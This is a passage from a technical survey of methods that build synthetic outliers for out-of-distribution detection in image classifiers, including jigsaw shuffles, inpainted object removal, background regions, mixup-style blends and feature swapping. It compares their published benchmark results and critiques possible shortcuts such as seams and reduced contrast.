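Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, assume that an engineer can produce altered images that lie entirely outside the support of the real data. Random noise meets this condition but carries little information, so they look for alterations that stay close to real photographs. Convolutional networks are better at capturing local detail than overall layout. Shuffling an image's patches like a jigsaw keeps the detail but breaks the layout, which should force the network to learn the layout.

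They test this mainly on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Sinha and colleagues add altered images to the fakes, usually three for every generated image. If g is the density of generated images and λ their share of the fakes, the ideal discriminator estimates

p(x) / [ λ g(x) + (1 − λ) q(x) ]

They prove that, with unlimited data, the best generator still reproduces the real distribution exactly. Then g = p, and with λ = 0.25 the ratio is 4 for every real image and 0 for every jigsaw. Without jigsaws in training, the ratio would be 1 for every real image, and training would not determine its value for a jigsaw.

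One way to check the assumption is to look at the quality of the generated images. Sinha and colleagues measure this with the FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, the FID was 18.64 without any alteration.

| Alteration | FID when added to the real images | FID when added to the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Mirror flip | 16.65 | 124.32 |
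| Gaussian noise | 44.41 | 18.72 |

Treating mirrored photographs as fakes ruined the generator, because a mirrored photograph is still plausible and so violates the assumption. Noise satisfies the assumption, and using it as the fakes changed almost nothing.

Better image generation doesn't imply better detection, however. Sinha and colleagues also used the discriminator's output as a detection score, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

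| OOD data | AUROC, ordinary discriminator | AUROC, trained with jigsaws |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 70% | 69% |
| House numbers | 75% | 61% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 35% | 58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 64% |
| Average | 57% | 63% |

The discriminator did learn the training task. Its raw output had been about the same for a photograph and its jigsaw, but after this training it was typically about 10 higher for the photograph. However, the average gain comes from two datasets on which the ordinary discriminator did worse than guessing, and detection of house numbers fell by 14 points. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, detection improved by one point. The discriminator uses no class labels, so a classifier's uncertainty between known classes can't inflate these figures. The results are weak evidence that a model learns much about new classes from jigsaws alone, although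 a discriminator is a poor detector anyway.

### Training a classifier against jigsaws

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring using jigsaw puzzles for out-of-distribution detection*, train a classifier on jigsaws directly. They cut each training image into a 3-by-3 grid, shuffle the nine pieces, and minimise

average over originals of [ −log p(y | x) ] + λ × average over jigsaws of ‖v‖²

where v is the list of raw outputs for a jigsaw and λ is 1. If every raw output is zero, the softmax gives every class the same probability, which is also the goal of outlier exposure. The new term is stricter. Ten raw outputs of 5 would give an even split too, but they would cost 250.

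The detection score also uses the size of the raw outputs. Yu and colleagues compute α, the average second-largest raw output over the training images. For a new image, they subtract α from every raw output, set negative results to zero, and add up the squares. Suppose α is 2. A horse image with raw outputs of 9 and 2.5, and the rest below 2, scores 49 + 0.25 = 49.25. An apple image with raw outputs of 3, 2.8 and 2.5, and the rest below 2, scores 1 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 1.89.

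They fine-tuned a small vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. FPR95 in this section is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted.

| Test | AUROC, ordinary → jigsaw training | FPR95, ordinary → jigsaw training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six far-OOD datasets | 96.13% → 99.79% | 24.32% → 0.98% |
| CIFAR-100, six far-OOD datasets | 85.95% → 97.57% | 63.08% → 9.10% |
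| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 93.86% → 95.70% | 36.24% → 19.39% |
| ImageNet, four OOD datasets | 80.49% → 86.47% | 68.59% → 49.91% |

The ordinary classifier uses MSP, so the comparison changes both the scoring method and the training. In the first row, MSP applied to the jigsaw-trained network reached 99.42%, which means most of the gain came from the training.

Some of the far-OOD results are suspiciously good. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell from 65.83% to 0.03% on the scenes of Places365, but was still 20.95% on house numbers. Scenes are usually among the hardest test images for CIFAR-100, and Kim and colleagues report an FPR95 of 70% or more on them. Resolution may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues enlarged every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a CIFAR photograph seven times blurs it, but a scene photograph that starts out larger stays sharp. The seams of a jigsaw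 may also be sharper than the rest of the enlarged picture, so a network that learned to reject sharp edges would reject both jigsaws and scenes.

The test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 doesn't have this problem, because both datasets consist of 32-by-32 photographs. On this test, the share of new-class images wrongly accepted fell by almost half. This is the best result for jigsaws on semantic shift, but the transformer had already learned many kinds of object from ImageNet, and jigsaws may have helped it to use that knowledge. Yu and colleagues also don't separate the effect of the training from that of the score on this test.

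The gain also depends on the type of network. With a small convolutional network, also pretrained on ImageNet, jigsaw training reached an AUROC of 92.94% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Another method, which trains on heavily corrupted blends, reached 95.85%. Yu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are worse at relating distant patches.

### TagFog: how much comes from the jigsaws?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TagFog*, combine jigsaws with text. They ask ChatGPT to describe each class and pass the description to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to represent pictures and text in the same space. Training then pulls the representations of each class's images towards CLIP's representation of its description. A supervised contrastive loss also draws images of the same class together. The jigsaws form an extra class, but the detection score ignores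 that class's output, so they can affect detection only through the features that all classes share.

Chen and colleagues tested every combination of the three parts. These are average AUROCs over several far-OOD datasets:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 87.43% | 92.12% |
| Jigsaws only | 89.17% | 93.42% |
| Text anchors only | 88.38% | 93.78% |
| Contrastive loss only | 88.27% | 93.40% |
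| Text anchors and contrastive loss | 89.82% | 93.87% |
| All three | 90.47% | 94.67% |

Used alone, jigsaws improved the result by 1.74 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.30 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Added to the other two parts, they improved it by only 0.65 and 0.80. Much of what the network learns from jigsaws therefore overlaps with what it can learn from text and from comparing images. The gains are real but modest, and none of the test sets is a near-OOD set like CIFAR-10.

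### Could the network just look for the seams?

Chen and colleagues cut each 32-by-32 CIFAR image into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Number the patches 1 to 16 from left to right and top to bottom. One random shuffle might be:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Row 4 | 15 | 6 | 13 | 4 |

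The four rows and four columns each have three internal borders, for a total of 24. Patch 2 sits above patch 6, as it did in the original, so that border is invisible. The other 23 are seams, where 8 pixels on one side meet 8 unrelated pixels on the other. A random shuffle leaves 1.2 of the 24 borders intact on average.

A program can find these seams without recognising anything, just by comparing the brightness jumps between pixels 8 and 9, 16 and 17, and 24 and 25 with the jumps elsewhere. Chen and colleagues crop and resize the jigsaws at random during training, which moves the seams but doesn't remove them. A network that relies on the seams will reject every jigsaw and accept a clean photograph of an apple.

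To separate the seams from the lost structure, an experimenter can add seams to an image whose layout is intact:

| Image | Seams? | Layout intact? |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | No | Yes |
| Original with the jigsaw's border lines drawn on it | Yes | Yes |
| Jigsaw | Yes | No |

If a network trained against jigsaws rejects the middle image as strongly as the jigsaw, it is detecting seams. A stricter control is to draw the same lines on the ID images during training, so that seams no longer distinguish them from the jigsaws. Any improvement that remains on clean images of new classes must come from the layout.

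*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports the simpler kind of control, for grids of 2, 4 and 8 patches per side. Shuffling reduced the performance of trained classifiers more than overlaying lines did, so seams alone don't explain the drop. A related test in *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) scrambles or averages the pixels of a patch from one image, then inserts the patch into another image. This still changed the classifier's decision in a few cases, which the paper attributes to edges and other artefacts.

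Both experiments used ordinary classifiers, which were not trained to reject jigsaws. The experiments show that shuffling destroys structure that classifiers use, but they can't show whether a network trained to reject jigsaws learns that structure or only the seams. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues include a control for this in their main experiments.

Yu and colleagues do vary the number of pieces, which gives indirect evidence:

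| Grid | Internal borders | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 1.76% | 17.93% |
| 3 × 3 | 12 | 0.98% | 9.10% |
| 4 × 4 | 24 | 0.97% | 9.76% |
| 5 × 5 | 40 | 1.12% | 9.73% |
| 7 × 7 | 84 | 1.23% | 18.24% |
| 9 × 9 | 144 | 2.50% | 21.67% |

With four pieces, the object sometimes stays intact in one of them, and classification accuracy fell from 87.19% to 86.45%. With many pieces, Yu and colleagues suggest, the network may attend only to the edges between them. But grids of 3 to 5 work much better than the others on CIFAR-100, which would be hard to explain if the network learned only those edges. The averages include the enlarged scenes and textures, though, so sharpness could still account for part of the pattern.

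The best grid also varies with the method. Sinha and colleagues got their best results with a 2 × 2 grid. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) shuffles images only at test time and measures how much less probable they become under a model of ID images. That model never trains on shuffled images, so it can't learn seams as a shortcut, but larger pieces still usually worked better than a 4 × 4 grid of 8-pixel patches.

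### Erasing the object and hiding the hole

Kim and colleagues remove the object instead of breaking it up. Their method, KIRBY, uses a trained classifier to compute an activation map, which scores each pixel from 0 to 1 by how much it supports the predicted class. They erase every pixel that scores 0.3 or more. An inpainting algorithm then fills the hole from its edges inwards with the surrounding colours. In a photo of a bird on a branch, a blurred patch of branch and sky would replace the bird.

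A small two-layer rejection network learns to separate the originals from these copies, using the classifier's internal features as input. The classifier stays fixed, so its accuracy on accepted images can't fall. Inpainting leaves smears, so Kim and colleagues replace about half of the copies with untouched crops of the same photographs, taken as far from the erased regions as possible.

They added these steps one at a time. The figures are AUROCs averaged over six far-OOD datasets. STL-10 is a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs in ten classes.

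| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random region blanked out | 95.16% | 88.10% | 83.35% |
| Object region blanked out | 95.30% | 88.81% | 84.28% |
| Object region inpainted | 96.33% | 90.07% | 87.76% |
| Inpainted copies and background crops | 97.03% | 92.31% | 89.50% |

Finding the object and removing it, rather than blanking a random region, added less than a point on every dataset. This small gain is consistent with the idea that the method works by removing the object, because the random region covers 25% to 50% of the image and will often hit the object. Both versions also leave a blank area, which the rejection network can detect regardless of what used to be there.

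Comparing maps from different layers is a fairer test of whether locating the object helps. With inpainting and crops, maps from the classifier's early layers, which respond to edges and textures, gave 90.08% on CIFAR-100. Maps from its last block, which cover the object better, gave 92.31%. So removing the right region does seem to help once the hole is less obvious. A visible hole can also work, since filling it with a flat average colour reached 92.07% on CIFAR-100, though inpainting was about two points better on STL-10.

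A version of KIRBY that only decides whether to accept or reject an image reached 97.82% on CIFAR-10 and 93.11% on CIFAR-100. In the same comparison, outlier exposure with real web images reached 98.34% and 84.60%. Beating real outliers by more than eight points on CIFAR-100 is impressive, but on scenes, where a shared background should matter most, KIRBY reached 78.94% and real outliers 81.93%. The six test sets also don't include the sea and mountain photographs that motivated the method.

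### Background that nobody has altered

The crops in KIRBY have no seams or smears. Some later methods use only material like this, taken from inside the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of feature lists, one for each region, and averages them before it classifies the image. An engineer can skip the averaging and classify each region separately. In a picture of a penguin, regions on the bird get a high probability for "penguin" and regions of snow get a low one.

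*Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) labels a region as an outlier if the correct class gets less than 5% there, and as ID if it gets more than 95%. An extra network output learns to separate the two groups while the classifier trains. On ImageNet, the method's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 92.26%, compared with 81.99% for MSP. On ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs that fool ImageNet classifiers, it reached only 74.43%, while the best method in the comparison reached 81.15%.

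*Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* fine-tunes a finished classifier and selects background regions in the same way, with a cut-off of 10% or 1%. It then penalises the length of their feature vectors:

average over background regions of max( ‖z‖ − μ, 0 )

where z is the feature vector of a region and μ a length below which the penalty stops. With the same detection score before and after, an energy score computed from the raw outputs, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 83.64% to 92.11%. This isolates the effect of the training, which the comparisons of whole methods don't.

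The results also fit the explanation better than KIRBY's do. On ImageNet-100, the method had the highest AUROC of the methods compared on two scene datasets, SUN (95.05%) and Places (92.77%). On textures it reached 93.85%, behind a contrastive method's 97.44%. The paper argues that textures lie far from natural photographs in the network's feature space, so learning to ignore natural backgrounds helps less.

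Using unaltered regions avoids the objection about seams, but what counts as background then depends on the classifier. If it recognises penguins by their heads, it may mark the feet as an outlier. The regions also aren't strictly separate, because the features of one region depend partly on the pixels around it.

*LoCoOp* (2023) applies the idea to CLIP when only a few labelled images are available. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a text prompt for each class. *LoCoOp* trains these prompts on the labelled images, and also trains them to match the background regions of those images less well. The AUROC was 91.53% with one image per class and 92.69% with 16. Each image contains many background regions, so the method has many outliers to train on even with few labelled images.

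With 16 images per class, *LoCoOp* classified known objects less accurately than the same prompt training without background outliers. The paper's explanation is that the network can no longer use background cues, such as grass to help identify a dog. With one image per class, accuracy was higher because the extra training signal outweighed the loss of these cues.

Random crops are riskier to use as outliers than selected regions because they may contain the whole object. Random cropping is also a standard augmentation. Chen and colleagues crop their training images to as little as 20% of the original area and keep the label, so a patch of empty sky may be labeled "airplane" in their method and be treated as an outlier in KIRBY.

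### When the pieces still show the class

These methods all assume that the class depends on an object that shuffling or erasing can destroy. But in a picture of gravel, cloth or tree bark, each patch shows the class as well as the whole picture does. Shuffling the patches of a gravel picture produces another picture of gravel, except for the seams between patches. A network trained to treat this picture as an outlier can learn to detect the seams, or it can become less confident about real gravel.

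Even after the patches of a photograph are shuffled, a network may still recognise the object in it. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reports that, for most categories, object detectors made the same prediction with similar confidence after an object's patches were swapped until its shape was barely recognisable. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) finds that CLIP's representation of what an image shows is also robust to shuffled patches. For such networks, using a shuffled image as an outlier may amount to mislabelling an ID image.

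The effect of shuffling also depends on image resolution. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), shuffling did more damage on Tiny ImageNet than on a dataset of larger photographs, because small images lose more of their useful features. A 4 × 4 grid that breaks up a horse in a CIFAR image may leave a horse's head recognisable in one patch of a large photograph. Chen and colleagues use an 8 × 8 grid for ImageNet-100, which makes the pieces smaller relative to the object but creates up to 112 seams.

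Scenes cause a similar conflict for background outliers. CIFAR-100 has classes for cloud and sea, so water is background in a photograph of a whale but the labelled class in a photograph of the sea. Jigsaws of the sea are hardly better as outliers, since they still mostly show water. In the CIFAR-100 results of Chen and colleagues, the full method raised the AUROC on house numbers from 90.02% to 92.77% but lowered it on the scenes of Places365 from 82.25% to 79.13%.

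## Do blends of training images make good outliers?

Blending two photographs avoids the seams of a jigsaw and the hole left by erasing an object. A blend of a cat and a dog might fall between the two classes, close to where near-OOD images appear. Whether it does depends on the blending method, and what the network learns from the blend depends just as much on the target output assigned to it in training.

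### What is the right answer for half a cat and half a dog?

Mixup takes two training images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, draws a share t between 0 and 1, and forms

x̃ = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₂

ỹ = t y₁ + (1 − t) y₂

Each label is a list of class probabilities. To make outliers, an engineer keeps the blended image but replaces the averaged label with either equal probabilities for every class or an extra class called "unknown".

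Suppose a ten-class network classifies an equal blend of a cat image and a dog image as 46% cat, 46% dog and 1% for each of the other eight classes. If the network also has an "unknown" output that receives 1%, that leaves 45.5% each for cat and dog.

| Target for the blend | Lowest possible loss | Loss for this answer | Highest known-class probability at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged labels | 0.69 | 0.78 | 50% |
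| Even split over ten classes | 2.30 | 3.84 | 10% |
| Extra class "unknown" | 0 | 4.61 | 0% |

With averaged labels, the network's answer is nearly perfect because it only has to identify the two animals in the picture. The even split requires it to detect both animals but favor neither, while the extra class requires it to treat the blend as a separate category. For these two targets, the outlier exposure optimum applies again, with q as the density of blends, so the result depends on where the blends lie.

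### Ordinary mixup can make detection worse

Many engineers already train with averaged labels because mixup improves classification. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found that it can badly damage OOD detection. They trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and scored each image by the entropy of its class probabilities, a measure of how evenly the network spreads them:

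| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 88.61% | 86.44% | 96.00% |
| Mixup | 97.01% | 83.17% | 84.02% | 87.53% |
| RegMixup | 97.46% | 89.63% | 90.19% | 96.72% |

Mixup made the network better at its normal task but worse at detecting unfamiliar images, by more than eight points when those images were house numbers. Pinto and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier work, which had reported that mixup gives reliable uncertainty estimates.

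In their explanation, engineers draw t from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and the α that gives the best accuracy is usually about 0.2. At that value, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. But t is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on an unblended photograph with its original label. As a result, it becomes less certain about both familiar and unfamiliar images.

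The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so mixup must also have changed that order. A plausible reason is that confidence started highest on clean ID images and dropped the most there, so their scores fell into the range of the OOD images' scores.

RegMixup repairs this by keeping the normal loss alongside the mixup loss:

loss = CE(f(x₁), y₁) + η CE(f(x̃), ỹ)

where CE is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and Pinto and colleagues set η to 1. Clean photographs now teach the network to be confident about clean photographs. With that secured, the best α rises to 10 or 20, and most blends contain 40% to 60% of each image. To see the effect, Pinto and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes and moved from one image to the other in 20 steps. The ordinary network stayed confident nearly all the way across.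 The mixup network was uncertain almost everywhere, including near the ends. The RegMixup network was confident at the ends and uncertain in between, which they call an entropy barrier.

In the hardest cases, the repair does more to undo mixup's damage than to improve on ordinary training. Against CIFAR-100, the gain over ordinary training is one point. A CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 gained 0.2 points (81.06% to 81.27%), although the same network gained almost ten on house numbers (79.68% to 89.32%). On ImageNet, all three kinds of training scored between 55% and 58% against photographs chosen to fool classifiers.

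### Between two classes, or inside a third?

A blend of two training images can look like a real example of a third class. On a calculator display, a 6 lights every segment except the upper right, and a 9 lights every segment except the lower left. Averaging the two images produces an 8 with two segments at half brightness. A network trained to classify this blend as unknown would learn to assign lower confidence to real 8s.

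The mixture of two classes may lie close to a third, which *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) calls a fatal problem of blending pixels. A blend of two photographs, such as a double exposure of a cat and a horse, must rarely match a real picture pixel by pixel. Such a match is easier to imagine among the features that a network computes. If one feature measured the number of wheels, averaging a unicycle and a tricycle would give the value for a bicycle. The risk should grow with the number of classes, since more classes leave less empty space between them.

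*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes its equal blends of training images as in-distribution. It therefore adds other outliers by fitting one bell-shaped distribution to the features of all the training images and sampling from its low-probability outer regions. A person would call the same blends obviously fake. Both descriptions can be right, because doubled outlines make a blend useful as an outlier only if the network's features register them.

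The share t also matters. A blend of 95% cat and 5% dog looks like a cat with a faint smudge, and training the network to reject it makes the network less confident on real cats. The 2025 method fixes t at 0.5 for this reason. Averaged labels avoid the problem without fixing t, because their target for that blend is 95% cat. Random pairing causes another error, because one pair in ten in CIFAR-10 shares a class, and a blend of two cats is a poor example of an unknown class.

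### Blending features instead of pixels

PROSER, a method by Zhou and colleagues, adds an output for unknown classes, called a placeholder, to a trained classifier. It runs two images of different classes through the first half of the network, takes a randomly weighted average of their intermediate features, and sends the mixture through the second half. It trains the network to assign this mixture to the placeholder.

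Zhou and colleagues also train the placeholder on ordinary photographs. For a picture of a cat, the first part of the loss trains the classifier to predict "cat" as usual. The second part removes the cat output and trains the placeholder to have the highest of the remaining outputs, so it should rank second for every image of a known class. For an image of a new class, none of the known classes is correct, so the placeholder has a good chance of ranking first. Finally, they shift the placeholder's output by a constant so that the classifier accepts 95% of held-out ID images.

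Their main argument for blending features instead of pixels is that a network can rearrange its features during training. Pixels are fixed, so a pixel blend that looks like a third class will always look like it. If the features of a cat and a horse average to something like a dog, training can move the features of dogs away from that average. Training can also draw each known class into a tighter group, which leaves more room between classes.

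Zhou and colleagues tested this mostly by hiding classes within one dataset. On CIFAR-10 they trained on six classes and used the other four as OOD data:

| Test | Plain softmax | Best earlier method | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six classes known | 67.7% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes known, 50 from CIFAR-100 unknown | 80.5% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes known | 57.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
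| House numbers, six digits known | 88.6% | 93.5% | 94.3% |

In three of the four rows, the known and unknown images come from the same collection, with the same resolution and processing. A network can't separate them by sharpness or low contrast, so these rows are better evidence about new classes than most tests of pseudo-outliers. Accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes hardly changed, at 92.6% compared with 92.8%.

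The comparison with plain softmax is less reliable because Zhou and colleagues copied the baseline figures from earlier papers. The earlier method in the middle column used the same network design and splits, so the six-point gain over it on CIFAR-10 is more reliable. Part of the gain comes from training the placeholder on ordinary photographs. In a separate test with 15 known CIFAR-100 classes, feature blends and the placeholder each improved on a plain classifier when used alone, and using both worked best.

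Feature blends can't show doubled outlines, but they may be recognizable by their shorter length. The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either, so the later layers could learn to reject short feature vectors. This shortcut might still be useful, since CSI relies on unfamiliar images having shorter representations.

### Averaging ten images

If a blend of two images is too similar to real ones, an engineer can blend more images together. Zhao, Cao and Lin, in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, average ten random training images with equal weights and fine-tune a trained classifier on the blends. They judged that blends of five images still resembled the originals, while blends of ten or more looked clearly different. Detection improved as they blended more images and levelled off at about 20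 per blend.

Their target differs from the three above. They pick the label y of one of the ten images at random and train the network to deny it:

−log [ 1 − f(y | x̃) ]

A blend has no clear correct class, so its label names a class it doesn't belong to. In effect, this is a weaker way of training the network to give every class equal probability. When the network can't tell which classes went into a blend, each class is equally often the one ruled out, and the average loss is lowest, at 0.105, when every class receives 10%. If the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the loss rises only to 0.25, a much smaller penalty than outlier exposure gives the same answer. So it isn't surprising that replacing these labels with several other kinds lowered performance by only about one point.

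The argument works only if some classes are absent from each blend. Ten random CIFAR-10 images cover between six and seven classes on average, so this usually holds. Zhao and colleagues claim to prove that it holds for blends of up to 1,000 images. That is wrong for random draws, because 50 images cover all ten classes about 95% of the time. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which blend ten images.

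Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten-image blends as outliers raised its average AUROC over eight OOD datasets from 78.7% to 82.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, the AUROC was 89.8%. That comparison does not include a plain classifier, but Zhao and colleagues got 88.7% from the same network with noisy copies as outliers and 84.4% with ordinary mixup. The low mixup figure agrees with Pinto and colleagues' findings. The blends' narrow lead over noise suggests that they add little on near-OOD images.

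Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments*, report much larger gains from similar blends. Their method, Multiple Input Mixup, averages about ten images, randomly changes the blend's colours, brightness and contrast, rotates it by up to 90 degrees and shifts it by up to 20%. The training target splits probability evenly across the classes. The method needs only one epoch of fine-tuning and uses plain MSP as the detection score. Mean AUROC on seven OOD datasets rose from 0.912 to 0.966 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.772 to 0.880 for CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.95% to 74.41% on CIFAR-100.

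For such a cheap method these are striking numbers, and the CIFAR-100 results are worth taking apart:

| OOD data | Plain MSP | Multiple Input Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 0.746 | 0.917 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.856 | 0.967 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.754 | 0.915 |
| Textures | 0.736 | 0.860 |
| House numbers | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.739 | 0.741 |

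The gain averages 13.7 points on the four cropped or resized sets, where resizing artefacts may make detection too easy, and 6.9 on the other three. The method gained almost nothing on Places365. Choi and Na didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 in either direction, so the results don't show how well the method detects new classes photographed in the same style.

Choi and Na also report that their method beats outlier exposure with real images on CIFAR-100, by 0.880 to 0.718, but this result is best ignored because their CIFAR-100 baselines look wrong. The 0.718 is below the 0.772 of plain MSP, and far below what Kim and colleagues got from outlier exposure on a different group of far-OOD sets. On resized Tiny ImageNet, Choi and Na's outlier exposure network scored 0.536, close to guessing. The energy score and the largest raw output usually rank images almost identically, and in Choi and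 Na's tests they scored 0.9229 and 0.9225 on CIFAR-10, but 0.673 and 0.819 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where the baselines look normal, outlier exposure beat their method by 0.982 to 0.970.

### The grey shortcut

Averaging many photographs produces a nearly uniform grey-brown image, because averaging reduces how much each pixel varies. If a pixel's value has standard deviation σ across the training images, the sum of n independent values has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so the standard deviation of the blended pixel is σ/√n.

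| Images in the blend | Remaining pixel standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 22% |

Blending ten images reduces contrast by a factor of about three, which a network can measure without recognising any object. Rejecting low-contrast images separates nearly all ten-image blends from ordinary photographs, but it doesn't help determine whether a crisp picture of an apple is an outlier.

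The colour changes that Choi and Na apply afterwards blur this cue but probably don't remove it, since even a 50% increase in contrast would raise a blend to only 47% of the normal level. Their rotations and shifts may add another cue. Rotating a square picture by, say, 30 degrees leaves empty corners, which image software usually fills with black, and Choi and Na don't apply this step to the ID images. One epoch of training is enough, which is convenient but also what one would expect if the blends were easy to spot.

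Nobody has shown that the network uses contrast. An engineer could test this by stretching each blend's contrast by √10, about 3.2, around its average colour before training, or by randomly reducing the contrast of the ID images. If the gain remained, contrast couldn't explain it. Neither Choi and Na nor Zhao and colleagues report such a control. The trend with the number of images fits both explanations, because larger blends are greyer and also look less like any class, which is the explanation Zhao and colleagues prefer.

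### Swapping features, and adding fractals

In 2025 two groups tried to move blends further from the training data. In *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues use systems that take two kinds of input, such as a camera image and a laser scan of the same street. Their method, Feature Mixing, computes a list of features for each input, picks N random positions in each list, and swaps the values between the lists. Training then pushes the network's probabilities for the mixed features towards an even split. The researchers argue that averaging features, as mixup does, places some supposed outliers inside the ID distribution.

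They prove that swapped features fall in unlikely regions if the two kinds of features have different averages. They also prove that the swap moves the features by at most √(2N) times the largest difference between a value in one list and a value in the other. The engineer can therefore use N to control how strange the outliers are.

| AUROC | No outliers | Averaged features | Feature Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
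| Video actions, mean over four OOD datasets | 92.60% | 93.96% | 94.17% |
| Street scans, SemanticKITTI | 86.98% | 86.81% | 91.47% |
| Street scans, nuScenes | 82.60% | 83.82% | 86.83% |
| Simulated streets, CARLA-OOD | 57.24% | 57.94% | 92.98% |

On whole videos, averaging did nearly as well as swapping. On street scans, where the network labels every point separately, averaging helped little or not at all. One likely reason is that a few classes, such as road and vegetation, fill most of a street, so two random points often share a class and their average is an ordinary example of that class. PROSER avoids this by excluding pairs from the same class.

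Swapped features are easy to recognize, because no real scene produces a laser value in a camera position. The network seems to have learned to do more than spot these misplaced values, since its AUROC on unusual objects in the road rose by 36 points on the simulated streets. But for the video classifier, AUROC on kitchen recordings fell from 97.70% to 96.34%. Liu and colleagues also tried a version for a single kind of input, which splits one feature list in half and swaps values between the halves. It raised the AUROC on video slightly, from 83.14% to 84.41%, but they did not try it on the photograph benchmarks used elsewhere in this field.

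Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, argue that outliers made from training images stay too close to those images. They blend each photograph with a fractal, a computer-generated pattern with detail at every scale, and keep the photograph's label. Then they mix the features of the blended photographs with one another. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to the mixtures, take the least likely ones as outliers, and train the network to give these outliers different energy scores from the blended photographs.

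The mean AUROC over five far-OOD datasets was 98.10% on CIFAR-10 and 91.21% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.86% and 73.48% for MSP. The feature blends contributed little to this gain. When Jung and colleagues removed one step at a time and tested a CIFAR-10 network on cropped scenes, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted rose from 6.00% to 7.05% without the feature blends, and to 11.25% without the fractals. The fractal pictures keep their class labels, so they work as ordinary augmentation, not as outliers. As with Multiple Input Mixup, the CIFAR-100 network improved little on Places365 (82.43% against 81.09% for MSP), and there was no near-OOD test.

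### Blending with real outliers

A blend of two training images leads from one known class to another. If one of the two is a real outlier, the path leads out of the known classes altogether. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, built MixOE on this idea for classifiers that make fine distinctions, such as between species of birds. They blend each training image with a web photograph, either pixel by pixel or by pasting in a rectangle, and set the target to

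t × (correct label) + (1 − t) × (even split)

With ten classes, a blend that is half cat and half web photograph should get a 55% probability for cat, and one that is 90% cat should get 91%. To reach these targets, the network has to estimate how much of the known object remains, so the shortcut of only detecting that a picture is a blend helps less.

Plain outlier exposure didn't help detect new species or models. At a threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, it detected on average between 1.0 and 3.6 points fewer of these outliers than MSP did, across datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. MixOE with pasted rectangles detected between 4.3 and 12.8 points more than MSP, and classification accuracy rose by about one point. On some datasets, though, MixOE improved the detection of easy outliers less than plain outlier exposure did. With a bird classifier, it detected 23.2 points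 more of the aircraft, cars and butterflies than MSP, compared with 29.3 for plain outlier exposure.

One version in the same experiments blends only ID images and averages their labels, while keeping the normal loss, much as RegMixup does. It improved detection of new species and models less than MixOE did, and rarely improved detection of easy outliers. Adding it to plain outlier exposure lowered accuracy by up to ten points. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting targets for images that the network represents almost identically. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on MixOE for the same kind of fine distinctions.

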